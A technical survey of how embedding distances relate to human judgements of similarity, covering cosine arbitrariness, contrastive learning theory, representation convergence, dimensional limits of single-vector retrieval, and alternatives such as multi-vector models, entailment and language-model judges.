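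Five of the seven test sets that Ai used come from public competitions held between 2012 and 2016, so developers of newer models may have included the sentences, or even the ratings, in their training data, deliberately or by accident. A high score would partly reflect memorization and overstate how well the model does on sentences that nobody has rated.

### Items, instructions and raters

These tests are good evidence that a learned distance can predict a typical person's answer better than a surface distance can. This is useful for a photo library whose search results should look right to most people. But each score is an average over the items that researchers sampled, and an average can hide a consistent fault. DreamSim's 96.2% leaves about 80 errors in 2,120 test sets, and the score would be the same if those errors were scattered at random or if most of them involved, say, the number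 of birds in a picture. In the second case, DreamSim would be a poor choice for sorting photographs of flocks by size. The score also doesn't cover pictures altered to mislead the model, because the researchers didn't include any.

Similarity judgements also depend on the instructions people are given. Fu and colleagues didn't specify in what respect pictures should be compared, and they kept only the sets on which people made the same choice, so their results can't show how people would judge similarity in a particular respect. Those judgements could change with the respect, as in Goodman's suitcase example, but a distance computed from one fixed vector per picture would stay the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models don't account for context, which Born and colleagues later added.

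The people who judge similarity may also differ from the people who will use the distance. Zhang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, as did the researchers behind THINGS, according to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*. Three of the main tests of learned image distances draw on one online workforce. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that similarity may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. If 60% of people consistently group a tomato with fruit and 40% with vegetables, a model that always chooses fruit gets the best possible score on that comparison but is always wrong for the other 40%.

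## Does training fix the distances, or are they partly arbitrary?

A score for agreement with people describes only one set of embeddings. If the same training could have produced embeddings with different distances between them, then each distance is partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this can happen in a simple kind of model.

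### Stretching the axes

The model is matrix factorization, a common method for recommending films or products. It starts from a table of which users chose which items. Training gives every user and every item a vector, and the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item. Engineers often use the cosine between two items' vectors to measure how similar the items are.

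Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 1). The predicted scores are 4 and 2. If we double the first coordinate of both films and halve the user's first coordinate, the scores stay the same, but the cosine between the films changes:

| Change | Films | User | Scores | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
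| First axis of films doubled | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (1.5, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 |
| Second axis of films doubled | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (3, 0.5) | 4 and 2 | −0.6 |

In general, let X be the table of users' choices, B the table of item vectors, and XA the table of user vectors, so that the model predicts XABᵀ. If we multiply the columns of A by the numbers in a diagonal matrix D and divide the columns of B by the same numbers, D cancels out of the product ABᵀ. Whether training has a reason to prefer one D depends on the objective. Steck and colleagues compare two common ones:

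- first objective = ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- second objective = ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here the double bars with a square mean the sum of the squares of all entries. Both objectives add a penalty for large numbers, weighted by λ, so that the model doesn't fit noise. The first depends only on the product of A and B, so every D scores equally well. The second penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which fixes the scale. If a user's coordinate and a film's coordinate have to multiply to 4, then 4 and 1 give a penalty of 16 + 1 = 17, while 2 and 2 give only 8. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, which leave all cosines unchanged. But in earlier experiments the first objective predicted new data better, so an engineer who cares most about predictions has a reason to choose it even though its cosines are arbitrary.

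The extreme case is a model with as many dimensions as items. Under the first objective, one choice of D puts all the item vectors at right angles to each other, so every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another choice gives very different cosines but exactly the same predictions.

Steck and colleagues knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items, so they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. They trained embeddings of 50 numbers and compared the cosines with the true groups. Three reasonable choices of D under the first objective and the unique solution of the second gave four very different patterns of similarity between items. They made the comparison by eye and did not score each result.

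### Vectors of fixed length

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but attributes it to the training. The models in question are trained on dot products, which doesn't constrain the angles that people later measure. CLIP and other contrastive models scale every vector to length one before computing the loss, so they can't freely stretch an axis, which would normally change the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already ignores length. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they tested only the simple model.

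Bouhsine's proof has a gap, though. Suppose a stretch multiplies the square of every item's i-th coordinate by sᵢ. If an item b has length one both before and after, then

(s₁ − 1)b₁² + … + (sₖ − 1)bₖ² = 0.

Contrary to Bouhsine's conclusion, b doesn't have to be zero on every axis that the stretch changes, because a positive term can cancel a negative one. For example, the four vectors (±1, ±1)/√2 all have squared coordinates of 0.5. Scaling the squares by 1.5 and 0.5 turns them into 0.75 and 0.25, which still add up to 1, so all four vectors keep their length. But the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 goes from 0 to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

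Such arrangements are rare. Each item adds one equation, so with k axes, k items in general position (without coincidences of this kind) leave sᵢ = 1 as the only solution. Ruling out stretches along slanted directions as well takes k(k + 1)/2 items. For embeddings of 768 numbers, that is 295,296 items, and many photo libraries and search engines hold far more. The reply therefore works in practice for large collections, though not for every arrangement.

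Even so, a unique distance can be meaningless. A program could compute a vector of length one from the letters of each photograph's file name, and the cosines between these vectors would be unique without measuring how similar the photographs are. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines from their second objective are the best measure of semantic similarity.

### Hidden factors

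To connect the distances with something outside the model, we need an assumption about where the data come from. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that each picture x comes from a short list z of hidden factors, such as the position of an object and the colour of the light. An unknown process g turns the factors into pixels, and two different lists never give the same picture. They also assume that:

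- the lists of factors are spread evenly over a sphere;
- the two members of a positive pair have similar factors, z and z′, and the chance of a pair is proportional to e^(κ z·z′), so that all factors vary equally within pairs;
- there are unlimited negatives, and training finds the best possible f.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the embeddings are the hidden factors themselves, apart from a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. With unlimited negatives, the InfoNCE loss is smallest when the model's probabilities for which items form pairs match the true ones. The model's probabilities are proportional to e^(f(x)·f(x′)/τ), where τ is the temperature, and the true ones are proportional to e^(κ z·z′). When the two match, the dot product of any two embeddings is a constant times the dot product of their hidden factors. Only a rotation or reflection, combined with a change of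 scale, multiplies every dot product by the same constant. So in this idealised case the distances between embeddings are not arbitrary, because they equal the distances between the hidden factors behind the pictures, apart from the constant scale.

To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues generated data from ten hidden factors with a randomly weighted neural network. They trained a contrastive model on the data and measured how well a linear formula recovered the factors from the embeddings. The formula explained 99.4% of the factors' variation when the assumptions held, and at least 98.1% in eleven settings that broke them. Recovery failed only when random items were more alike than the two members of a positive pair, because the model could no longer distinguish positives from negatives.

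The high scores in the eleven settings show that the embeddings contain the factors, but not that they preserve the distances between them. A linear formula can stretch axes, so the scores would be the same if training had doubled the length of one axis.

The assumption that all factors vary equally within pairs is also unrealistic. For example, cropping a photograph can move an object a long way without changing what kind of object it is. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, simulated ten factors, five of which varied more within pairs than the rest. Ordinary contrastive training recovered almost nothing of the five that varied more. A new loss that learns a separate weight for each dimension recovered all ten.

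On real photographs, the new loss made it easier for a simple classifier to tell from the embedding how someone had altered a small photograph, for example in brightness or contrast. Average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 80.5% (guessing would give 50%). But accuracy at naming the photograph's subject fell from 90.9% to 88.4%, and on the larger ImageNet collection it fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. An embedding that ignores the lighting is better for recognising a bridge. The engineer who decides how strongly to crop and recolour the pictures therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much each factor counts in the distance.

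### What the loss leaves open

Many embeddings come from models such as image classifiers and language models, which aren't trained on pairs. These models predict a label or a next word from the dot products between an item's embedding and a vector for each possible answer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that applies to them. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. That map can stretch some axes more than others, so two models with identical predictions can give different cosines for the same two items.

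Nielsen and colleagues prove that when two models' predictions are only nearly identical, their embeddings need not match, even up to a linear map. A model that is almost certain a picture shows a cat assigns tiny probabilities to "truck" and "ship". If the clusters of trucks and ships swapped places, those probabilities would still be tiny and the loss would hardly change. In one constructed example, the gap between two models' predictions shrank from 0.89 to 0.0001 while their embeddings stayed almost entirely unrelated.

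Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on small photographs. The two runs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. Trucks were next to automobiles both times, so the closest relation stayed the same while a more distant one changed. These embeddings had only two dimensions, far fewer than usual. In separate tests on simulated data, wider networks produced more similar embeddings, so the effect may be smaller in large models.

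### Crowding into a cone

In many models, all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the similarity of two unrelated texts would be near 0, typically within about 1/√d of it for embeddings of d numbers, or 0.04 for 768 numbers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found much higher values in three early language models. In most of the middle layers of GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6, and in the last layer the average was almost 1. But this varies between models. According to *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), the vectors lie in a narrow cone in the two smaller versions of GPT-2 but are spread evenly in the two larger ones.

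Suppose we take vectors of length one and add to each the same vector, which has length 3 and is at right angles to all of them. A pair with a cosine of c now has a cosine of (c + 9)/10, so opposite vectors go from −1 to 0.8 and unrelated ones go from 0 to 0.9. The L2 distances and the order of the cosines don't change. A ranked list is therefore unaffected, but the cosine values are impossible to interpret without knowing the model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that unrelated texts receive a large positive cosine, at a level that differs from model to model.

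Real embeddings also have defects that can change the order. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) lists several that researchers have found: a few dimensions can dominate the cosine, word frequency distorts it, and longer texts tend to be closer together. The length effect matters for studies that use cosines to test whether writers who get help from a language model produce more similar stories, because a change in length could look like a change in content.

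One proposed remedy, called whitening, rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. But this is a stretch of the kind that Steck and colleagues describe, and it changes the cosines without adding information about meaning. Contrastive training also reduces crowding, as we would expect from a loss that rewards uniformity. The best amount of spread depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that an even spread tends to help with rating sentence similarity and with search, while classification and clustering can benefit from tighter groups. For engineers working with an existing model, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a simple check of whether the model's cosines are reliable.

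### Do different models agree?

If separately trained models arrived at the same distances, those distances could hardly be accidents of one training run. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their embeddings converge on a shared representation of the world, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

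Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models, but still small in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama and found an overlap of 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance.

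Text models agree with each other much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program that translates one text model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. They trained it to produce vectors that resemble the second model's, to recover the original vector when translating back, and to preserve the dot products between texts. They then translated the embedding of a new text and checked which of 8,192 real embeddings was nearest. For 20 combinations of text models, the nearest embedding was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time. This would be very hard if the arrangement of texts in each model were arbitrary.

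The results were weaker further from the training data. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% on medical records, and from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP. The experiment also shows crowding. When translating from the model Granite to the model GTE, a simpler method produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.85 to the correct ones, yet it never picked out the right text. The new program averaged 0.87 and was right 95% of the time.

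*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questioned the evidence for convergence between image and text models. Some measures of agreement compare all the similarities in one model with all those in another. These measures give higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are random and unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Better models tend to have both more dimensions and more layers, so measured agreement would rise with model quality even if real agreement didn't.

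To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only agreement above what shuffled data usually reach. They then checked how strongly agreement rose with the quality of the language model:

| Measure of agreement | Correlation before correction | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| All similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
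| Overall shape (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) show that correcting for picking the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

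Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they searched 15 million pictures and captions instead, the overlap between the image and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The image model's nearest match might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Two image models, or two text models, still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in the larger collections. Agreement between image and text models also stayed stable when the neighbourhood was set to 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection. Both kinds of model therefore place cars near other cars, but they differ on which cars are most alike. This fits Goodman's view, since neither model is wrong to group cars by a different respect,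 such as pose or make.

Whether all this counts as convergence depends on which differences between models we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences those are. If we allow any linear map between two models, agreement can be trivial, because with 500 texts and embeddings of 768 numbers, a linear map can turn almost any set of vectors into any other. If we allow only rotations, the models would have to agree on every distance, and models with different designs and training generally don't. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

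Models can also agree for reasons other than the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models by linear CKA and found an agreement of 0.864 between untrained models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the networks' shared design. Models that learn from similar text can also share faults. Luisto found, for example, that several very different models place antonyms about as close together as synonyms.

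## What can one vector per item not express, and what are the alternatives?

Search systems usually use a single-vector model, which computes one vector for each item before seeing any queries. Even with perfect training, the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which groups of items a query can bring to the top of the list. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, expressed this limit as a formula and built a test around it.

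### How many answers fit in one space

Suppose a collection holds n documents, and every possible set of k documents has to be the answer to some query. All vectors have length one. For each set S, there must be a query vector u_S whose dot product with every document in S is at least 2γ higher than with any document outside S. The margin γ leaves room for noise and rounding. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

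d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof shows that query vectors for different sets can't be close together. Take two sets S and T, a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The margin gives two inequalities:

- u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ
- u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding them gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so C(n, k) · γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

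Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they consider typical of real models. For a million documents, the bound is then 425 dimensions if k = 100 and 3,296 if k = 1,000. Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

However, a margin of 0.1 is impossible for such large answers, whatever the dimension. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for k = 100. To see why, compare the average vector of the k relevant documents with the average of all the others. If every relevant document scores at least 2γ higher than every other document, these two averages must be at least 2γ apart. But the average of k vectors typically lies within about 1/√k of the average of the whole collection, so some sets can't have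 a larger gap than that. Putting the largest possible margin into the formula gives more realistic figures for a million documents:

| Documents per answer | Bound at γ = 0.1 | Largest possible γ | Bound at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.35 | 21 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.16 | 62 |
| 100 | 425 | 0.05 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 | 0.016 | 1,899 |

When k is large, the true requirement is higher than the last column shows. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a margin of this order requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), while the formula of Weller and colleagues gives roughly that number divided by log k. The requirement still grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, which helps explain why vectors of about a thousand numbers work for very large collections.

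Without a margin, the size of the collection doesn't matter at all. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that 2k dimensions are enough for dot products. One way to see this is to number the documents and give document x the vector (x, x², x³, x⁴). If the right answers are documents 3 and 7, the polynomial

−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

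is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Its coefficients, apart from the constant, make up the query vector, so four dimensions are enough for any pair. But this construction depends on tiny differences between huge numbers. With 50,000 documents, the last entry reaches 6 × 10¹⁸, and after scaling to length one, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for a construction of this kind is only about 10⁻²⁰.

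All these results also assume that every set of k documents is an answer somebody might want. Most sets of 100 documents from a million have nothing in common that anyone would search for. Weller and colleagues reply that a query can join unrelated topics with "or", such as a request for novels that either date from 1849 or are by George Sand. QUEST, a dataset with such queries, contains 325,000 documents and 20 right answers per query. There are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, and the dataset's 3,357 queries test almost none of them.

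Requiring that queries be able to produce every possible order of the items is stricter still. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, show that this takes at least n − 1 dimensions for n items. For example, if three items each have a one-number vector, a query can sort them only from smallest to largest or the reverse, which is two of the six possible orders.

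### Who likes quokkas?

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?". Each profile lists what that person likes, and each query has exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all come from a group of 46, because 46 profiles form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give every query a different pair.

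The score is recall at 100, the share of the right profiles that appear among the first 100 results. The single-vector models stayed below 20%. BM25, a keyword formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, came close to perfect. The search company Mixedbread tested newer models in Mixedbread's *Beyond the Limit*, with similar results:

| Method | How it compares texts | Recall at 100 |
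|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | one vector each | 4.95% |
| Cohere Embed 4 | one vector each | 5.7% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | one vector each | 6.9% |
| Voyage 4 Large | one vector each | 8.95% |
| BM25 | keywords | 93.6% |
| Wholembed v3 | several vectors each | 98.0% |

At least one dense-vector method is an exception. Wizwand's *Retrieval on LIMIT* leaderboard lists NUMEN at 93.9%, so methods that compare vectors can score well on this test.

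Keyword search does well because each query repeats a phrase from the right profiles. Weller and colleagues made a small version with only the 46 relevant profiles and replaced the items in them with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries together and answered every query correctly. On the same task, even the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its first two results.

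### Why dimension alone doesn't explain the failure

Weller and colleagues also fitted vectors directly to the right answers, without a language model. With this method, 12 dimensions were enough for all the pairs among the 46 profiles. The embedding models that failed on those profiles had up to 4,096 dimensions, so they had enough dimensions but didn't produce vectors that gave the right answers.

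The loss function used to adjust the vectors also affects how many dimensions they seem to need. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss and estimated from results on small collections that vectors of 1,024 numbers can handle all pairs among at most about 4 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that scores each pair separately, and needed only about five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents.

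*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called drowning, in which more irrelevant documents outscore relevant ones as a collection grows. Suppose each profile lists 48 things a person likes, each thing has its own random direction, and the profile's vector is the sum of those directions, scaled to length one. A query for one of the 48 things has a cosine of about 1/√48 = 0.14 with the profile. Irrelevant profiles score 0 on average, but with 256 dimensions their scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√256 = 0.06, so about 1% of them exceed 0.14 by chance. That is about 10 profiles in a collection of 1,000 and 520 in a collection of 50,000.

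With 1,024 dimensions, the chance scores vary by only 0.03, and a typical relevant profile would have almost no irrelevant ones ranked above it. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which also has 1,024 dimensions, reached a recall at 100 of only 2.65%, so adding up random vectors should work far better on this task than a trained language model does. Wang and colleagues also report that simple embedding methods can beat the published scores of single-vector language models on LIMIT.

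S and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on some of the LIMIT queries, and its recall at 10 on the others rose from about 1% to 40%. The models may have done badly before just because they had never seen profiles like these, but a model could get much of this gain without learning what anyone likes. A model that learned only to return the 46 profiles that are right for at least one query, in random order, would have a recall at 10 of 10/46 = 22% and a recall at 50 of 100%. The trained model's recall at 50 was indeed 100%.

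In a similar experiment, *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger Qwen3 model answered all its training queries perfectly but placed 6.8% of the right profiles in the first two results for new queries. Choosing two of the 46 profiles at random would give 4.3%. A model with several vectors per text scored 99.8% on the same new queries.

Training on LIMIT also made the single-vector model worse at ordinary search. S and colleagues found that its recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions, dropped from 63% to 38%. Recall for a model with several vectors per text dropped only from 83% to 82%.

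Wikum and colleagues also asked how well search could work if the document vectors stayed fixed and each query had the best possible vector. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such query vectors could rank at least 95% of the right documents first. The query vectors that models actually computed rarely achieved 50%. However, the researchers used the right answers to choose the best query vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, some direction often picks out a few given documents, even if they have nothing in common. The 95% therefore shows that good query vectors exist for these documents, but not that a model could compute them from the words of the query.

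They also prove that finding the right query vectors can be hard in principle. They constructed a task in which a small network could answer every query perfectly, but any training method that uses only averages over the examples would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. A method that solves equations from individual examples learns the same task quickly. The task is artificial, since adding one keyword to a query can change the right answers completely.

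### Negation, word order and quantities

A LIMIT query only has to match one item in a list, but the meaning of many sentences also depends on how their words fit together. If a model averages the vectors of the words, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get the same embedding. Current models take word order into account, so the two embeddings differ, but contrastive training does little to separate them, because a random negative almost never contains the same words in a different order. Training also does little to separate "take 5 mg" from "take 50 mg", because a random negative almost never differs only in the dose. A model can get a low loss by recording the topic and most of the words.

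*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests how search models handle negation, using pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a model must rank the right document first for both. Most search models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and many did worse. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and fails the pair. Models that read the query and document together did best. In a 2025 repeat of the study, language models that compared several documents at once did better still, though not as well as people.

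Image models have the same weakness. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud and colleagues tested models such as CLIP on 79,000 examples, including requests for pictures that contain one thing but not another. The models often did no better than guessing. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so training on captions provides few examples of negation.

Training on suitable examples can reduce these errors, as it did for the negation models described earlier. But an engineer has to anticipate each kind of difference and supply training pairs for it. For example, a model that has learned to separate "safe" from "not safe" may still place "5 mg" next to "50 mg".

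### Similarity under a stated condition

Goodman demanded that people name the respect in which they compare things, and C-STS, a dataset by Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), does this for sentences. Each of its nearly 19,000 examples has two sentences, a condition that names the respect, and a similarity rating from 1 to 5. In one example, the first sentence describes a basketball player shooting a three-pointer, and the second describes a man throwing a tennis ball into the air to serve. The sentences are similar in the motion of the ball, which goes up in both, but not in its size.

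If people rate a pair 5 under one condition and 1 under another, a fixed score must be wrong by at least 2 points on average, however the model is trained.

An embedding model that takes instructions can include the condition, but every item then needs a separate vector for each condition. A million documents and ten conditions require ten million vectors. The condition also has to be known before the search starts.

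The best models in the original study had a rank correlation with people's ratings below 0.5. This is partly due to problems with the ratings. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) re-rated the validation set and gave a different rating to 55% of the examples, partly because some conditions were unclear. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether "the activity" in the two ball sentences means playing a sport or playing a particular game.

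### Several vectors per item

A multi-vector model keeps a vector for each word or piece of a word, or for each small patch of an image. To compare a query Q with a document D, it usually uses a formula called MaxSim:

score(Q, D) = the sum over query vectors Qᵢ of the largest dot product Qᵢ · Dⱼ over all document vectors Dⱼ.

For "Who likes quokkas?", the vector for "quokkas" is matched with the most similar vector in each profile. In the earlier example with random directions, a profile that mentions quokkas scores 1 for this word. The highest score that occurs by chance among 48 other items is only about 0.14, so adding irrelevant profiles makes little difference.

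*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons left open whether multi-vector models do better only because they store more numbers, in which case one long vector might work as well as many short ones. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) answered this for one family of search tasks. As these tasks grow, a single vector would need exponentially many numbers to rank all the relevant documents first, while a set of vectors would need only polynomially many. In a test based on these tasks, training improved single-vector models only slightly but multi-vector models substantially. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that such constructions don't show that several vectors are better for every task.

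The main drawback of using many vectors per item is the extra storage and computation. One model for page images stores 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers for each page. That makes 131,072 numbers, 32 times as many as in a single vector of 4,096. *FLASH-MAXSIM* (2026) calculates that the standard way of comparing one such page with 10,000 others takes 21 gigabytes of memory to hold the dot products. The paper's program computes the same scores without storing all the dot products.

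MaxSim can also favour longer documents, because they have more vectors and therefore more chances of a high match. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) found a length bias in practice, though in some kinds of model only in extreme cases. MaxSim can still miss differences in word order, because it finds the best match for each query vector separately. If each vector depended only on its own word, "The dog bit the man" would match "The man bit the dog" perfectly.

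Multi-vector models also do poorly on long, vague queries. *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested two of these models on descriptions of half-remembered things, with a median length of 121 words. Training the models on a small number of such queries made their results 16% to 29% worse.

### Reading both items together

A model that reads two texts together can check who bit whom and whether a "not" changes the answer. It can also take a condition into account, since the condition is just more text. Engineers call such a model a cross-encoder if it was built to score pairs, but a general-purpose language model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro can do the same job.

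These models are too slow to compare a query with everything in a large collection. A LIMIT profile has about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so reading all 50,000 profiles for one query would require processing about 5 million tokens. With embeddings, the system processes the profiles once, then compares them with each query using only dot products.

Search engines therefore often use a fast method to find perhaps 100 candidates and a slower model to rank them. The slower model can't recover anything the fast method missed. If a single-vector model finds only 7% of the right LIMIT profiles in its first 100 results, even a perfect second model still ends up with 7%. Combining keyword search and embeddings in the first step would help on LIMIT, but the second model still wouldn't see a relevant document that both methods missed.

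### Two-way entailment

Sometimes we only need to know whether two texts mean the same thing. One test is whether each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The bridge is red and old" entails "The bridge is red", but not the reverse, so they differ in meaning. If the drug and the medicine are the same thing, "The drug is now safe" and "The medicine no longer poses a danger" pass the test, while "The drug is not safe" fails the test with either sentence.

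Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used this test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They had a language model answer the same question several times and grouped the answers by two-way entailment, which another model judged. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −the sum of p(c) · log p(c) over all groups c.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers. If all ten mean "Paris", there is one group and the entropy is 0. If seven mean "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Nice", the entropy is 0.80. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give log 10 = 2.30 in both cases. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be making up its answer.

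The method requires several answers and many entailment checks. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks, although comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group takes fewer. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0.

Two-way entailment is a poor general measure of closeness because it has no degrees. "The bridge is red" and "The bridge is crimson" fail the test, just as "The bridge is red" and "The dog is asleep" do. Two-way entailment judgements may also not sort answers into consistent groups. A model might label "about 100 people" as equivalent to "about 105", and "about 105" as equivalent to "about 110", but not "about 100" as equivalent to "about 110". The groups would then depend on which answer came first.

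### Meaning as what could come next

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*. They represent the meaning of a text by the probabilities that a language model gives to all the ways the text could continue. This extends Harris's idea about words to whole texts, since two texts are close if the same things can follow them. In a simple version, the distance between texts x and y is

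d(x, y) = the average of |log p(t | x) − log p(t | y)| over sampled continuations t.

Suppose the continuation "Patients can start taking it again" has a log-probability of −12 after "The drug is now safe", −13 after "The medicine no longer poses a danger" and −20 after "The drug is not safe". It then adds 1 to the distance between the first two sentences and 8 to the distance between the first and the third. The method needs no training on pairs, because any model that predicts text can supply the probabilities.

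Comparing two texts by their continuations takes far more computation than a dot product. Sampling 20 continuations from each text means generating 40 and computing the probability of each one after both texts. The result also depends on things other than meaning. A sentence and its French translation would be far apart because one will probably continue in English and the other in French. A formal and a casual version of the same message would have a similar problem. Someone could ask the model to continue in English or in a neutral style, but this again means choosing which differences to ignore.

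### Language models as judges

The most direct alternative is to ask a language model how similar two items are. The question can specify, in ordinary words, which kind of similarity matters, such as "Do these reports agree about the drug's safety?", and the model can explain its answer. GPT-5.4 did better than DreamSim on forced-choice tests of image similarity.

A judge has to examine both items for every comparison. Comparing each of 10,000 photographs with every other one takes about 50 million judgements, while an embedding model processes each photograph only once. Engineers can reduce this work by having judges label a sample of pairs and training an embedding model on the labels. That model still has the limits of one vector per item, and it also reproduces any errors in the labels.

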